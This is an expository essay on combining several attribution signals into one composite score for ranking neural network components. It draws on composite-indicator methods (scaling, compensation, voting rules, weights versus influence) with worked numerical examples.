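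Composites are practical because people struggle to compare many columns. Mazziotta (2024), in a presentation for the Italian statistics institute, argues that the eye cannot see more than three dimensions, so an analyst must either drop indicators or combine them. This problem matters less for most attribution scores, which combine only two to four signals. A scatter plot can show two signals for several hundred components at once. A composite is more useful when a researcher must choose a fixed number of components, such as the 20 heads a team has time to study by hand.

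Separate columns keep the trade-offs visible. For example, head 0 leads head 1 in most of the TabPFN composites only because of patching and entropy, so its lead is irrelevant to a reader who cares only about removal.

Analysis can also turn into advocacy. *Of apples and oranges* (Saltelli, 2006) places indices on a range from academic ones, which specialists build for their peers to uncover hidden dimensions, to advocacy-driven ones, which aim to capture headlines for a cause. Saltelli does not reject advocacy and counts public attention among the benefits of an index, but repeats the OECD Handbook's warning that people can misuse an index to support a policy they already favour if its construction is opaque or unsound. In interpretability, a researcher who wants a new attribution method to come first could try several formulas and publish the one that ranks it first.

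Index builders have several replies. In *Pointing the way*, El Kotob (2025), who contributes to the United Nations' Global Knowledge Index, compares an index to a passer-by who points out the road from Abu Dhabi to Dubai. The gesture is useful even though the angle is not exact, and so is an index, as long as nobody treats it as a definitive ranking. In *Behind the numbers*, Papadimitriou, Neves and Becker acknowledge that indices are difficult to build but argue that they can give an overall picture and start a public debate. Their centre at the JRC audits indices on request. Saltelli also cites the economist Amartya Sen, who at first opposed composite indicators but came to accept them because the Human Development Index put his concept of human capabilities into practice.

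These replies support only a modest use of attribution scores. Public debate is a good reason to publish a country index, but it hardly applies to a ranking of attention heads. El Kotob's argument applies if the score only produces a shortlist for further tests, because a rough direction is enough for that. It does not justify claiming that the third-ranked component matters more than the fourth. In *State-of-the-Art Report on Current Methodologies and Practices for Composite Indicator Development*, Saisana and Tarantola (2002) offer a compromise that suits both uses, which is to publish the composite together with the indicators behind it.

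### Combining models instead of explanations

Two networks trained on the same data can predict equally well and still give different importance to the same feature. *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations* (Paillard, Reyero Lobo and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways to handle this noise from training. One is to compute each feature's importance in every model and average the results. The other is to average the models' predictions and compute importance once, for the resulting ensemble. Both use a single importance method, so neither helps with choosing between signals.

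Their main measure is leave-one-covariate-out importance (LOCO), which is how much the prediction error rises when a model has to learn without the feature. The estimate is wrong to the extent that the trained models fall short of the best possible predictor. This shortfall is called excess risk, and

error in LOCO ≈ excess risk without the feature − excess risk with it,

plus noise that shrinks as the sample grows. Averaging the importance values reduces the noise but leaves the average excess risk as it was. Averaging the predictions can reduce the excess risk itself. If the right prediction is 10 and two models predict 8 and 12, each has a squared error of 4, and so the average error is 4. The ensemble predicts 10 and has no error.

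For squared error, Paillard and colleagues derive that the ensemble's error in LOCO is ρ + (1 − ρ)/B times the error from averaging importance values, where B is the number of models and ρ is the correlation between their outputs. With ten models and a correlation of 0.5, the ensemble's error would be 55% of the error from averaging. The derivation assumes that the systematic errors of the models with and without the feature cancel out, so the exact fraction is less certain than the claim that the ensemble has the lower error.

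The tests used neural networks and random forests on three synthetic problems with 20 features. The reference values came from samples of 100,000. The ensemble consistently gave more accurate LOCO values and better separated relevant from irrelevant features. Averaging importance values sometimes gave less variable estimates, but their bias was large enough to make the total error higher.

The advantage also appeared in real data. In a breast-cancer dataset with 50 genes, Paillard and colleagues kept the values of 10 known driver genes intact and shuffled those of the other 40 among patients to remove any link with the disease subtype. The ensemble's ranking recovered the drivers faster, especially near the top. In data on 46,382 UK Biobank participants, an ensemble of ten models explained 62% of the variance in body mass index, while the separate models averaged 54%. The ensemble also gave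 clearer importance to two proteins with known links to insulin and fat mass, whereas the averaged importance values for these proteins were hard to distinguish from zero. The true importance of each protein is unknown, so this result is weaker evidence than the synthetic tests.

The gain depends on the importance method. Permutation importance shuffles a feature's values and runs the same model again, so most of the excess risk cancels out and the ensemble brought little improvement. For integrated gradients, attributing the averaged model and averaging the models' attributions give identical results, because the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, and the same is true of the integral. If a feature scores 0.6 in one model and −0.2 in the other, both approaches give 0.2. The results can differ if a researcher transforms the attributions before averaging them. For example,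 averaging the absolute values gives 0.4 rather than 0.2. Scaling each model's attributions to length 1, as Vascotto and colleagues do, can also break the equality.

Combining models makes sense when the question is about the world, such as which genes drive a cancer. It doesn't suit a researcher who wants to understand one particular network, and neither does Vascotto and colleagues' average across models. Separately trained networks also don't generally have matching components. Head 5 in one network may not do the same job as head 5 in another, so an ensemble can improve a ranking of input features but not a ranking of one network's heads.

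### When to stop

A researcher can go through these steps in order and stop at the first one that makes a composite unnecessary or indefensible.

1. **Name the experiment that defines the target.** If nobody can name one, stop, because there is no way to tell whether the score is right.
2. **Check the cost of that experiment.** If it is affordable for every component of interest, rank by its results and stop.
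3. **If the signals estimate the same target, test the average.** Run the experiment on a random sample of components. If the average is no closer to the results than the best single signal, use that signal and stop.
4. **If the signals measure different things, look at the decision.** If a plot or a few columns are enough, or every signal selects the same components, stop.
5. **State the trade-off.** Say how much of one signal makes up for a given loss on another. If there is no defensible answer, show the signals separately and stop.
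6. **Correlate the trial composite with each signal.** The European Commission guide treats a correlation above 0.95 as a sign that one indicator dominates. In that case, consider reporting that signal alone.

For the TabPFN heads, a researcher interested in the effect of removing a head can stop at step 2, because Gupta and colleagues have already ablated all three. A researcher who wants a single head that is both necessary and able to restore the prediction can stop at step 4, since no head beats head 2 on either measure. Researchers need a formula only if they want to choose between heads 0 and 1 on both measures together.

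## Choosing a common scale and a rule for combining the signals

A researcher who still wants a composite after those checks has to put the signals on a common scale and choose a rule for combining them. Either choice can change the ranking, and the two interact because some rules fail on some scales.

### Five invented components

The table below gives invented values for five components of a model.

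| Component | Gradient attribution | Activation | Ablation effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 20 | 0.40 |
| B | 0.6 | 60 | 0.50 |
| C | 0.5 | 100 | 0.10 |
| D | 0.3 | 30 | 0.60 |
| E | 0.2 | 10 | 0.05 |

A, C and D each come first on one signal, B is second on all three, and E is last on all three. Four simple ways of combining the signals give four different results:

| Method | A | B | C | D | E | Order |
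|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of raw values | 21.4 | 61.1 | 100.6 | 30.9 | 10.3 | C, B, D, A, E |
| Average after min-max scaling | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0 | B, A, C, D, E |
| Product of raw values | 8 | 18 | 5 | 5.4 | 0.1 | B, A, D, C, E |
| Sum of ranks (low is better) | 8 | 6 | 8 | 8 | 15 | B, then A, C and D tied, then E |

Summing the raw values gives the same ranking as activation alone. Activations run into the tens, while the gradient and the ablation effect never exceed 1, so they barely affect the sum. The other three methods all rank B first and E last, but they differ on C and D.

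### Four ways to scale a signal

Let x be a component's value on one signal. The formulas use that signal's minimum, maximum, mean and standard deviation over all the components in the list.

| Scaling | Formula | Heavy tails | Signs | Zeros |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Min-max | (x − minimum) / (maximum − minimum) | One extreme value squeezes the rest together | Lost: the most negative value becomes 0 | A true zero can move, and the lowest value always becomes 0 |
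| Z-score | (x − mean) / standard deviation | One extreme value squeezes the rest together | Changed: a minus now means "below average" | A true zero moves unless the mean is 0 |
| Unit norm | x / √(sum of all x²) | One extreme value shrinks all the others | Kept | Kept |
| Rank | Position in the sorted list | No effect | Lost: the most negative value comes last | Lost: only the position remains |

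With equal weights, min-max, z-score and unit-norm scaling all give the order B, A, C, D, E, though the gaps differ. A leads C by 0.09 under min-max scaling and by only 0.02 under unit-norm scaling. Converting the signals to ranks discards the size of the gaps. On the gradient signal, A leads B by 0.4 and D leads E by 0.1, but both leads become one place.

Extreme values have a larger effect. Suppose C's activation is 1,000 instead of 100 and nothing else changes. Under min-max scaling, the other four activations lie between 0 and 0.05, so B's activation contributes much less to its score and B drops from first to third, behind A and C. Z-scores give the same order. Unit-norm scaling puts C first. The activation ranks don't change, because C already had the highest activation.

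Index builders often deal with extreme values before they scale. The OECD Handbook gives the example of the Environmental Sustainability Index, which trims its data by lowering values above the 97.5th percentile to that percentile and raising values below the 2.5th percentile to the 2.5th. Taking logarithms also pulls in a long upper tail, but it requires positive values and turns those near zero into large negative ones. Trimming an extreme activation removes the error if the value was mismeasured, but hides the most interesting item in the list if the component really is exceptional.

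Researchers also need to decide how to treat negative attributions before scaling. For example, min-max scaling turns three components' attributions of −4, 0 and 1 into 0, 0.8 and 1, so the component with no effect looks almost as important as the top one, and the component with the largest effect comes last. That may be right if the researcher wants components that support the output. If importance means the size of the effect in either direction, the researcher should take absolute values first, which gives scaled scores of 1, 0 and 0.25.

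When a method divides without subtracting, its results depend on where the scale puts zero. In an example from the OECD Handbook, an index averages temperature and humidity after dividing each by the leading country's value. From one year to the next, a country's score rises very slightly if the temperatures are in Celsius and falls very slightly if they are in Fahrenheit, because the two scales have different zeros. Activations have the same problem because a researcher can measure them from zero or from a component's usual level. Min-max scaling and z-scores avoid it by subtracting a reference value computed from the same data.

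### Min-max limits as hidden weights

The limits in the min-max formula don't have to be the lowest and highest values in the list. A researcher could take them from the whole model, from theory or from an earlier study. Kelemen, Szabó and colleagues, in *A sensitivity analysis of composite indicators*, show that this choice works as a hidden weight. If a signal has weight w, then one extra unit of it adds

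w / (upper limit − lower limit)

to the composite. Doubling the distance between the limits therefore has the same effect on the ranking as halving the weight. Moving both limits by the same amount adds a constant to every item and leaves the ranking alone.

Their example uses two emitters of carbon dioxide, at 3 and 8 tons. If 3 tons scores 0 and 8 tons scores 100, the emitters are 100 points apart, and a weight of 0.25 makes that a 25-point difference in the composite. If the scale starts at 0 tons instead, they are only 62.5 points apart, and the weight has to rise to 0.40 to produce the same 25 points.

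Kelemen and colleagues then changed the limits in two real indices without changing the data or the weights. The Environmental Performance Index ranks 180 countries on 40 indicators. Its biodiversity habitat indicator has limits of 0 and 1, but every country scores between 0.252 and 0.786. Using those two values as the limits has the same effect as multiplying the indicator's weight by 1/0.534, or about 1.9. Some countries moved four places in the overall ranking, and one gained nine places in the part of the index that covers ecosystems.

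The other index ranks European Union countries by their digital performance on 33 indicators. The upper limit for the share of firms that use AI was 75%, while the highest observed value was Denmark's 24%. Lowering the limit to 39% moved Denmark past Finland into first place. When Kelemen and colleagues used an algorithm to search for the limits that would change the ranking most, Belgium fell from 16th to 21st. That is a worst case, and some of the limits the algorithm found may be hard to defend, but the ranking changed without any change to the nominal weights.

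The same thing happens with the five components. Suppose a researcher takes the activation limits from the whole model, where activations run from 0 to 200, and leaves the other limits unchanged. The averages become 0.58 for A, 0.54 for B, 0.43 for D, 0.32 for C and 0.02 for E, so A overtakes B and D overtakes C. The formula still gives each signal a weight of one third, but the ranking is the same as the original limits would give with a weight of 0.18 on activation and 0.41 on each of the other two signals.

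### Sums, products and the choice of units

Changing a signal's units can alter a ranking by sums, but it never alters a ranking by products. Let g be the gradient attribution, a the activation and e the ablation effect. If new units multiply every activation by k, the sum becomes g + k·a + e, so k changes activation's share of the total. If the researcher records activations in thousands, the raw sums become 1.42 for A, 1.16 for B, 0.93 for D, 0.70 for C and 0.26 for E. C drops from first to fourth, although its properties are the same.

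Multiplying a signal by 2 doesn't give it more influence in a product, because every item's score doubles. The weight has to be an exponent, as in g · a² · e. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the signals' logarithms, so multiplying a signal by a constant, as a change of units does, adds the same amount to every item's sum, while an exponent multiplies the signal's logarithm.

Although a ranking by products doesn't depend on the units, it can change when the zero point moves. Suppose the researcher measures activation as the excess over a resting level of 10, which makes the five values 10, 50, 90, 20 and 0. The products become 15 for B, 4.5 for C, 4 for A, 3.6 for D and 0 for E, so C moves from fourth to second. Min-max scaling also subtracts a value, so it can change the ranking too. If the researcher applies it to the original values before multiplying, C ranks ahead of D instead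 of behind.

Min-max scaling creates a further problem because it always turns the lowest value of a signal into zero, and a single zero makes the geometric mean zero. This is why heads 0 and 1 of TabPFN both scored 0. A component could be the best on two signals and still tie for last place with one that is worst on all three. If the researcher replaces zeros with a small number, the score depends on the number chosen. An item with scaled values of 0, 1 and 1 has a geometric mean of 0.22 if the zero is replaced with 0.01, and 0.05 if it is replaced with 0.0001.

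Negative values are a worse problem because two minus signs cancel. A component with a gradient attribution of −1.0, an activation of 20 and an ablation effect of −0.40 works against the right answer on both signals that involve the output, yet its product is 8, the same as A's. When only one value is negative, a higher activation lowers the score. Products therefore suit signals that are positive by definition and have a meaningful zero. A researcher using signed attributions would need to take absolute values first, which loses the distinction between components that support the output and components that oppose it.

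### Attributions that add up to the output change

Some attribution methods have a useful property that a composite may not preserve. With integrated gradients, for example, the attributions of all the input features add up to the difference between the model's outputs on the input x and the contrasting input x′. A reader can then interpret each attribution as a share of that difference.

Suppose two methods both have this property for the same pair of inputs. Call the output change Δ and the two attributions of item i g_i and h_i. With weights w and 1 − w, the composite attributions add up to

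w · (sum of g_i) + (1 − w) · (sum of h_i) = w·Δ + (1 − w)·Δ = Δ.

The result requires only that the weights add up to one. If the researcher first divides one method's values by s and the other's by t, the total becomes Δ · (w/s + (1 − w)/t), which generally differs from Δ. Products of the two methods' values are not guaranteed to sum to Δ either.

The table below shows this for three items and an output change of 4.

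| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method 1 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Method 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Plain average | 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 4 |
| Average after min-max scaling | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0 | 1.17 |
| Product | 3 | 2 | 0 | 5 |

Min-max scaling also moves item 2 ahead of item 1. Here the researcher had no reason to scale, because both methods already measure the same output change in the same units. The OECD Handbook similarly advises against normalising indicators that are already on the same standard, such as percentages of firms, because this would lose information.

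Signed L1 scaling, which Popoola and Sheppard describe, keeps the property when all the attributions are positive but not when their signs are mixed. With all-positive attributions, it divides each method's values by Δ, so the results add up to 1 and remain shares of the output change. With mixed signs, values of 6, −3 and 1 add up to 4, but their scaled versions add up to 0.4, and another method with the same total and fewer negative values would get a different sum.

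None of this can fix a composite of the three signals in the five-component example. Activations are unrelated to the size of the output change. Ablation effects need not add up to that change, and they were both 0 for the two components that could each replace the other.

### How far one signal can make up for another

Compensation is the degree to which a high value on one signal can make up for a low value on another. The OECD Handbook illustrates it with two countries and four equally weighted indicators. One country scores 21, 1, 1 and 1, and the other scores 6 on everything. The arithmetic mean is 6 for both, but the geometric mean is 2.14 for the uneven country and 6 for the even one. A one-point gain also raises the geometric mean more when the indicator is low. Raising one of the 1s to 2 increases the uneven country's score by 19%, while raising one of the 6s to 7 increases the other's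 by 4%.

da Silva Vieira, Biggeri and colleagues (2026), in *Conditions and methods for creating composite indices of sustainable and inclusive wellbeing*, describe a family of averages that makes the degree of compensation an explicit number, p. With equal weights, the generalised mean of n scaled values is

M_p = ((x₁^p + … + x_n^p) / n)^(1/p).

The power mean with exponent p is the arithmetic mean when p is 1 and the harmonic mean when p is −1. It approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0. As p approaches −∞, it approaches the lowest value, so a high score on one signal can't compensate for a low score on another.

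If signal j falls by a small amount, signal k must rise by (x_k / x_j)^(1 − p) times that amount to keep the combined score the same. When each signal is divided by its highest value in the list, C has an activation of 1 and an ablation effect of 0.17. To make up for a small drop in ablation effect, C would need an equal rise in activation under the arithmetic mean, a rise 6 times as large under the geometric mean, and one 36 times as large under the harmonic mean.

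The table below applies four members of the family to the five components, after dividing each signal by its highest value.

| Average | A | B | C | D | E | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic (p = 1) | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.13 | B, A, C, D, E |
| Geometric (p near 0) | 0.51 | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.12 | B, A, D, C, E |
| Harmonic (p = −1) | 0.40 | 0.66 | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.11 | B, A, D, C, E |
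| Lowest value | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.17 | 0.30 | 0.08 | B, D, A, C, E |

B hardly moves because its three values are similar. D overtakes C and finally A, whose activation is only a fifth of the highest.

The right choice depends on what the signals measure. If a component has to be both necessary and easy to describe before it is worth studying, a high score on one quality shouldn't make up for the lack of the other, so a low p makes sense. If the signals are repeated noisy readings of one quantity, the arithmetic mean is better, because taking the lowest value would select the reading with the largest downward error.

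A researcher can check how much compensation a formula allows by scoring two invented items that have the same arithmetic mean. Da Silva Vieira and colleagues use one item with 0.4 on all five indicators and another with 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0. The arithmetic mean gives them equal scores, while the geometric mean gives the uneven item 0. They also compare the Adjusted Mazziotta–Pareto Index (AMPI), which subtracts a penalty for uneven values from the mean. Under the AMPI, the uneven item gets 62% of the even item's score if scores start at 0, but 90% on the index's own scale, which runs from 70 to 130. Because the percentage depends on the scale, anyone reporting it should state which scale they used.

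### Borda's and Condorcet's voting rules

Ranking components by several signals is like holding an election in which the signals are voters and the components are candidates. In the 18th century, Jean-Charles de Borda and the Marquis de Condorcet proposed election rules that use only the order in which each voter ranks the candidates. A researcher can therefore apply either rule to raw values without first putting the signals on a common scale.

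Borda's rule gives the last item on each list 0 points, the next one up 1 point, and so on, then adds up each item's points across the lists. For the five components, B gets 9 points, A, C and D get 7 each, and E gets 0. This method is equivalent to summing the ranks.

Condorcet's rule compares the items in pairs, and the item that is higher on more signals wins. B beats every other component and E loses to every other. The remaining three run in a circle:

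- A beats C on gradient and ablation.
- C beats D on gradient and activation.
- D beats A on activation and ablation.

No order of these three agrees with all the majorities. The Kemeny–Young method, which chooses the order that agrees with the most signals across pairwise comparisons, can't settle the matter because three orders tie. The signals therefore support only a partial ranking, with B first, E last and the other three unordered.

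The two rules often disagree even without a circle. An example in the OECD Handbook ranks four countries on 21 indicators. One country comes first on eight indicators, more than any other, but last on the remaining 13. Under Borda's rule, a second country wins with 44 points to a third country's 38. Under Condorcet's rule, the third country wins because it beats the second on 11 of the 21 indicators.

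Under Borda's rule, the order of two items can depend on a third, which is a weakness when the list of components is long. The Handbook gives a case in which seven indicators rank four countries and Borda's rule awards them 13, 12, 11 and 6 points. Without the country in last place, the other three get 6, 7 and 8 points, which reverses their order. In the five-component example, removing E doesn't change the order, but removing C breaks the tie between A and D in D's favour. A researcher who uses summed ranks should therefore decide which components to include before scoring them, because adding or dropping a group of inactive neurons could reorder the active ones.

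Condorcet's rule doesn't have this problem for a single pair, since comparing A with D involves only A and D. But circles become more likely as the number of items and indicators grows, which is a serious obstacle when ranking hundreds of components. The OECD Handbook concludes from Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem that no perfect rule exists. It recommends Condorcet's approach when the weights are meant to express how important each indicator is, and Borda's when they express how much of one indicator makes up for another. The weights in weighted sums and products also express this kind of trade-off, though many people interpret them as importance.

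Voting rules also don't account for how severe a weakness is. In da Silva Vieira and colleagues' example, one fictitious country has the worst value on both environmental indicators. Condorcet-style rules still rank it sixth of ten because it beats many countries on social indicators, while the arithmetic mean ranks it eighth and the geometric mean ties it for last.

### A test of four scaling rules on gene rankings

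Bensmail (2026), in *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels*, compared scaling rules on 10,000 logistic regressions trained to tell tumours from normal tissue by the activity of 1,000 genes. The models covered 100 ways of splitting the patients into training and test groups and 100 strengths of regularisation, which is a penalty that keeps a model's coefficients small. The most strongly and most weakly regularised models differed by only 0.21 percentage points in mean accuracy, but they ranked different genes highest.

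Bensmail then simulated researchers who average the explanations of 100 of these models and report the top 50 genes. Before averaging, each applied one of four rules to every explanation: dividing it by its length, by the sum of its absolute values or by its largest absolute value, or replacing its values with ranks. To compare the rules, Bensmail found the model whose own top 50 was closest to the reported list. The closest model's median regularisation setting was about 0.0215 under all four rules, for both SHAP and LIME, in a range from 0.001 (strongest) to 1,000 (weakest).

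The choice of models to average mattered far more. When the simulated researchers centred their range of settings on 10 instead of 0.01, the median setting of the closest model rose from 0.0015 to about 3.3. HMGCS2, a gene typical of the strongly regularised models, dropped from more than 80% of the reports to none.

Part of the reason scaling made so little difference is visible in a quantity that Bensmail calls the participation ratio:

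(sum of absolute values)² / (sum of squared values).

The square of an explanation's sum of absolute values divided by its Euclidean length estimates how many genes contribute substantially to the explanation. If ten genes have equal values and the rest have none, the estimate is 10. Its square root shows how much an explanation's influence changes when we switch between scaling by the sum of absolute values and scaling by the length. For SHAP, the estimate rose from 266 to 366 between the strongest and weakest regularisation, so the switch changes the relative influence of explanations from the two ends by a factor of √(366/266), or only about 1.17.

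Researchers can do the same calculation for their own signals. In the five-component example, the ratio is 3.9 for the gradient and 3.2 for activation, so the two rules should nearly agree. If C's activation were 1,000, activation's ratio would fall to 1.2, and switching rules would change the relative influence of the two signals by a factor of about 1.8.

In another analysis, Bensmail reconstructed a published method for predicting resistance to radiation and refitted it on 20 resamples of 915 tumour samples. Leaving out the scaling step changed only two of the 50 reported genes. How signs were treated had a larger effect. The closest refitted model contained 23 of the 50 genes with absolute values and 15 with signed values.

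Bensmail also replaced averaging with a rule that keeps every gene ranked in the top 50 by at least a given share of the models. With LIME and a threshold of 30%, this rule recovered 46% of the 11 genes found reliably only in the most strongly regularised models. Averaging recovered 36% when its list was cut to the same length. At a threshold of 70%, both methods returned 24 genes, which included none of those 11.

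These results support taking less care over scaling only when the signals are alike. Each average combined explanations from the same attribution method and from models trained on the same task, so they all had the same units. A composite of gradients, activations and ablation effects combines signals that don't share units.

### Seventeen methods on ten fictitious countries

da Silva Vieira and colleagues compared combining rules more widely. They invented ten countries with five indicators: carbon dioxide emissions, material footprint, life expectancy, education and income. They deliberately gave one country the worst values on both environmental indicators and another the worst values on all three social ones. They then ranked the countries with 17 methods. Thirteen of the 16 alternatives had a Spearman correlation of 0.88 to 0.99 with the plain arithmetic mean of min-max values. The table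 below lists nine of the 16.

| Method | How it works | Correlation with the arithmetic mean |
|---|---|---|
| AMPI | Mean minus a penalty for uneven values | 0.99 |
| Geometric mean | Root of the product | 0.97 |
| Copeland | Pairwise wins minus pairwise losses | 0.95 |
| Median percentile | Middle one of the five percentile ranks | 0.95 |
| Weighted mean | Arithmetic mean with unequal weights | 0.92 |
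| Minimum | Lowest value only | 0.88 |
| PROMETHEE | Weighted pairwise preferences that depend on the size of the difference | 0.75 |
| Data envelopment analysis | Each country gets the weights that maximise its own score | 0.56 |
| Principal component analysis | Weights follow the direction in which countries vary most | 0.55 |

The two methods that derive their weights from the data have the lowest correlations. Principal component analysis gave the environmental indicators negative weights because they correlate negatively with the social ones, so it ranked the country with the worst environmental record first. Data envelopment analysis ignored the weaknesses of the country with the worst social record, which tied it for second place. PROMETHEE's correlation is low partly because its weights are unequal. It is 0.90 when PROMETHEE is compared with an arithmetic mean that uses the same weights.

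The comparison suggests that, for an attribution score, the combining rule will matter most for components with very uneven signals, and that deriving the weights from the data is riskier than switching from one kind of mean to another. But the evidence is limited. The comparison covers only ten fictitious countries, and da Silva Vieira and colleagues warn against interpreting differences in correlation below about 0.1. They also did not examine alternative normalisations.

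Two rankings can also be highly correlated but differ in ways that matter to a researcher. For the five components, the rankings by product and by min-max average have a correlation of 0.90. Yet a team with time to study only three components would examine A, B and C under one method and A, B and D under the other. This difference matters because C has the highest activation but a small ablation effect, while D has the largest ablation effect.

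## Setting weights and measuring what each signal contributes

A weighted average also needs a weight for each signal. A signal's nominal weight, the one written in the formula, can differ greatly from its share of influence on the ranking, though readers tend to treat the two as the same. In many cases, no set of positive weights produces the influence that the researcher wants.

### Weights as exchange rates

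Suppose a score is 0.4 · gradient + 0.2 · ablation effect, with both signals on a scale from 0 to 1. If a component's gradient falls by 0.1, its ablation effect must rise by 0.2 to keep the score the same. The ratio of the weights therefore determines how much of one signal offsets a change in the other, and this amount is the same for every list of components.

A signal's influence on the ranking depends on the components being ranked as well as on its weight. If every component had the same gradient, the gradient signal could not affect the ranking, however large its weight. Index builders confuse influence with weight in a common procedure called budget allocation. Experts divide 100 points among the indicators according to importance, and the builders then use those points as weights, which set how much of one indicator makes up for a loss in another.

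### The main effect

Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2013), in *Ratings and rankings*, measure influence by the main effect, a quantity that the statistician Karl Pearson introduced in 1905 as the correlation ratio. It is the share of the composite's variance that would be expected to vanish if one signal were held fixed:

main effect of signal i = Var(E[composite | signal i]) / Var(composite).

E[composite | signal i] is the average composite score of items with a given value of signal i. To estimate the signal's main effect, a researcher fits a smooth curve to the composite as a function of the signal, then divides the variance of the fitted values by the variance of the composite. The result is 0 if the curve is flat and 1 if the signal completely determines the composite.

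If the curve is a straight line, the main effect equals the squared correlation between the signal and the composite. For other shapes, the squared correlation can understate the main effect. For example, if components with very low or very high values of a signal score well and those in the middle score badly, the correlation may be near 0 while the main effect is large.

Fitting a curve takes many data points, however. For one part of an index of African governance, with 53 observations, Paruolo and colleagues' estimate of the main effect ranged from 0.43 to 1.00 depending on how closely the curve followed the data. With only five components, a flexible curve could pass through every point and give every signal a main effect of 1, so the squared correlation is safer for short lists.

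### Equal weights with unequal influence

Paruolo and colleagues imagine a university dean who rates staff by the plain average of three indicators: publications, teaching and administrative work. In their first case, the indicators are uncorrelated, but publications have a variance of 7 and the other two have a variance of 1. The main effect of an uncorrelated signal is

(weight² · variance) / (sum of weight² · variance over all signals),

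so publications get 7/9 and the other two get 1/9 each. (The paper prints 1/63 for these two, which is a slip, because the main effects of uncorrelated signals in a sum add up to 1.) The formula squares the weights, so even signals with equal variances don't have influence in proportion to their weights. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, two such signals have main effects of 0.69 and 0.31.

In the second case, the dean standardises the indicators so that each has a variance of 1, but teaching and administrative work have a correlation of 0.7. For standardised signals with equal weights, the squared correlation with the composite is

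(sum of the signal's correlations with all signals, including itself)² / (sum of all entries in the correlation matrix).

| Indicator | Calculation | Squared correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Publications | 1² / 4.4 | 0.227 |
| Teaching | 1.7² / 4.4 | 0.657 |
| Administrative work | 1.7² / 4.4 | 0.657 |

Teaching counts almost three times as much as publications, although the formula treats them equally. Anbalagan and colleagues' score for AI agents could have the same problem, because two of its four signals summarise the same list of similarities.

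A signal can have a high main effect largely because it correlates with other signals. In *Weights and importance in composite indicators*, Becker, Saisana and colleagues (2017) separate the part of the main effect that comes from this correlation from the part that is the signal's own. To measure the signal's own part, they predict the signal from all the others and calculate how much of the composite's variance the unpredicted remainder explains. In the dean's example, only 0.116 of teaching's 0.657 is its own, and the other 0.541 comes from its correlation with administrative work. All of the 0.227 for publications is their own. Publications therefore contribute the most when only each signal's own part is counted, so a researcher should say whether influence includes what a signal shares with others.

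The table below gives squared correlations for the five invented components from the previous section, with equal weights and three ways of scaling.

| Scaling | Gradient | Activation | Ablation effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.03 |
| Min-max | 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.41 |
| Z-scores | 0.53 | 0.24 | 0.36 |

Z-scoring gives the signals equal variance but does not remove their correlations, which are 0.06 between gradient and activation, 0.27 between gradient and ablation, and −0.17 between activation and ablation. The gradient has the most influence on the composite score because only it correlates positively with both other signals.

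### Six real indices

Paruolo and colleagues compared nominal weights with main effects in six published indices. They divided each indicator's weight and main effect by those of the indicator with the largest weight. The last column of the table gives the biggest difference between these two ratios, which would be 0 if influence matched the weights exactly.

| Index | Nominal weights | Main effects | Biggest difference |
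|---|---|---|---|
| Human Development Index 2010 | Three equal | 0.84 to 0.90 | 0.07 |
| Index of African Governance | Five equal | 0.50 to 0.76 | 0.34 |
| Academic Ranking of World Universities 2008 | 0.10 or 0.20 | 0.65 to 0.88 | 0.36 |
| Times Higher Education ranking 2008 | 0.05 to 0.40 | 0.12 to 0.81 | 0.42 |
| Human Development Index 2009 | 0.11 to 0.33 | 0.78 to 0.84 | 0.63 |
| Sustainable Society Index | 1/7 or 2/7 | 0.04 to 0.64 | 0.91 |

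In the 2009 Human Development Index, school enrolment had a third of life expectancy's weight but about the same main effect (0.81 and 0.80). Correlations between the four indicators ranged from 0.70 to 0.81, so each ranked the countries in roughly the same way. Paruolo and colleagues call the weights "little more than cosmetic" in such cases.

The Sustainable Society Index has the opposite problem. Two of its parts, sustainable use of resources and sustainable world, each have a weight of 2/7, but their main effects are 0.64 and 0.06. Some of the index's parts correlate negatively, so a country that scores high on one tends to score low on another.

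### Why the wanted influence is often out of reach

For the five indices that use weighted sums, Paruolo and colleagues also calculated the weights that would give each indicator its declared importance. Four of the indices needed at least one negative weight. The fifth, the Sustainable Society Index, had a solution with positive weights, but the two parts that were meant to count equally needed weights of 0.16 and 0.41.

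Suppose the gradient and the ablation effect have a correlation of 0.9, and a researcher wants the gradient to count twice as much, as measured by squared correlation with the composite. If ablation gets no weight, the composite is just the gradient, and ablation's squared correlation with it is still 0.81, compared with 1 for the gradient. To reduce ablation's influence further, the researcher would have to give it a negative weight. In general, positive weights can't make one of two signals count twice as much as the other if their correlation is above about 0.71.

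Becker and colleagues had this problem with the Resource Governance Index, which covers 58 countries. The correlations between its four parts range from 0.41 to 0.82, and one part, reporting practices, is meant to count twice as much as each of the others. An algorithm found weights that achieved this, but one was negative (0.12, 1.30, −0.46 and 0.05). When the researchers allowed only positive weights, the algorithm gave almost all the weight to reporting practices. The parts still didn't have the intended influence, and South Africa fell 31 places in the ranking while Algeria rose 18.

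The same search worked well for an index of landscape water retention, whose five indicators are only weakly correlated. With equal weights, the slope of the land had about three times the influence of percolation to groundwater. Weights between 0.10 and 0.29 made all five indicators equally influential. Attribution researchers can therefore expect weights to control each signal's influence when the signals are nearly unrelated, and should check the correlations before they debate the weights.

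### An exact remedy and its cost

Beauducel and Kock (2026), in *Purely analytic composites*, give a formula that always produces the intended ratios of influence:

composite ∝ z R⁻¹ W.

Here z is the list of a component's standardised signals, R is the matrix of correlations between them, and R⁻¹ is its inverse. W contains the square roots of the wanted shares, so a researcher who wants one signal to count twice as much as another enters √2 and 1. The formula works because the covariances between the signals and the composite are proportional to R · R⁻¹W, which equals W. For standardised signals, this is the solution Paruolo and colleagues derived in 2013. They used it to check whether a target was attainable, while Beauducel and Kock recommend it for building composites.

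Beauducel and Kock tested the formula on simulated data with five indicators, two of which were meant to count four times as much as the other three. An ordinary weighted sum came close to this target when the correlations were similar but missed it when they varied widely. The new composite met the target in every case. The researchers simulated entire populations, so their correlations contained no sampling error.

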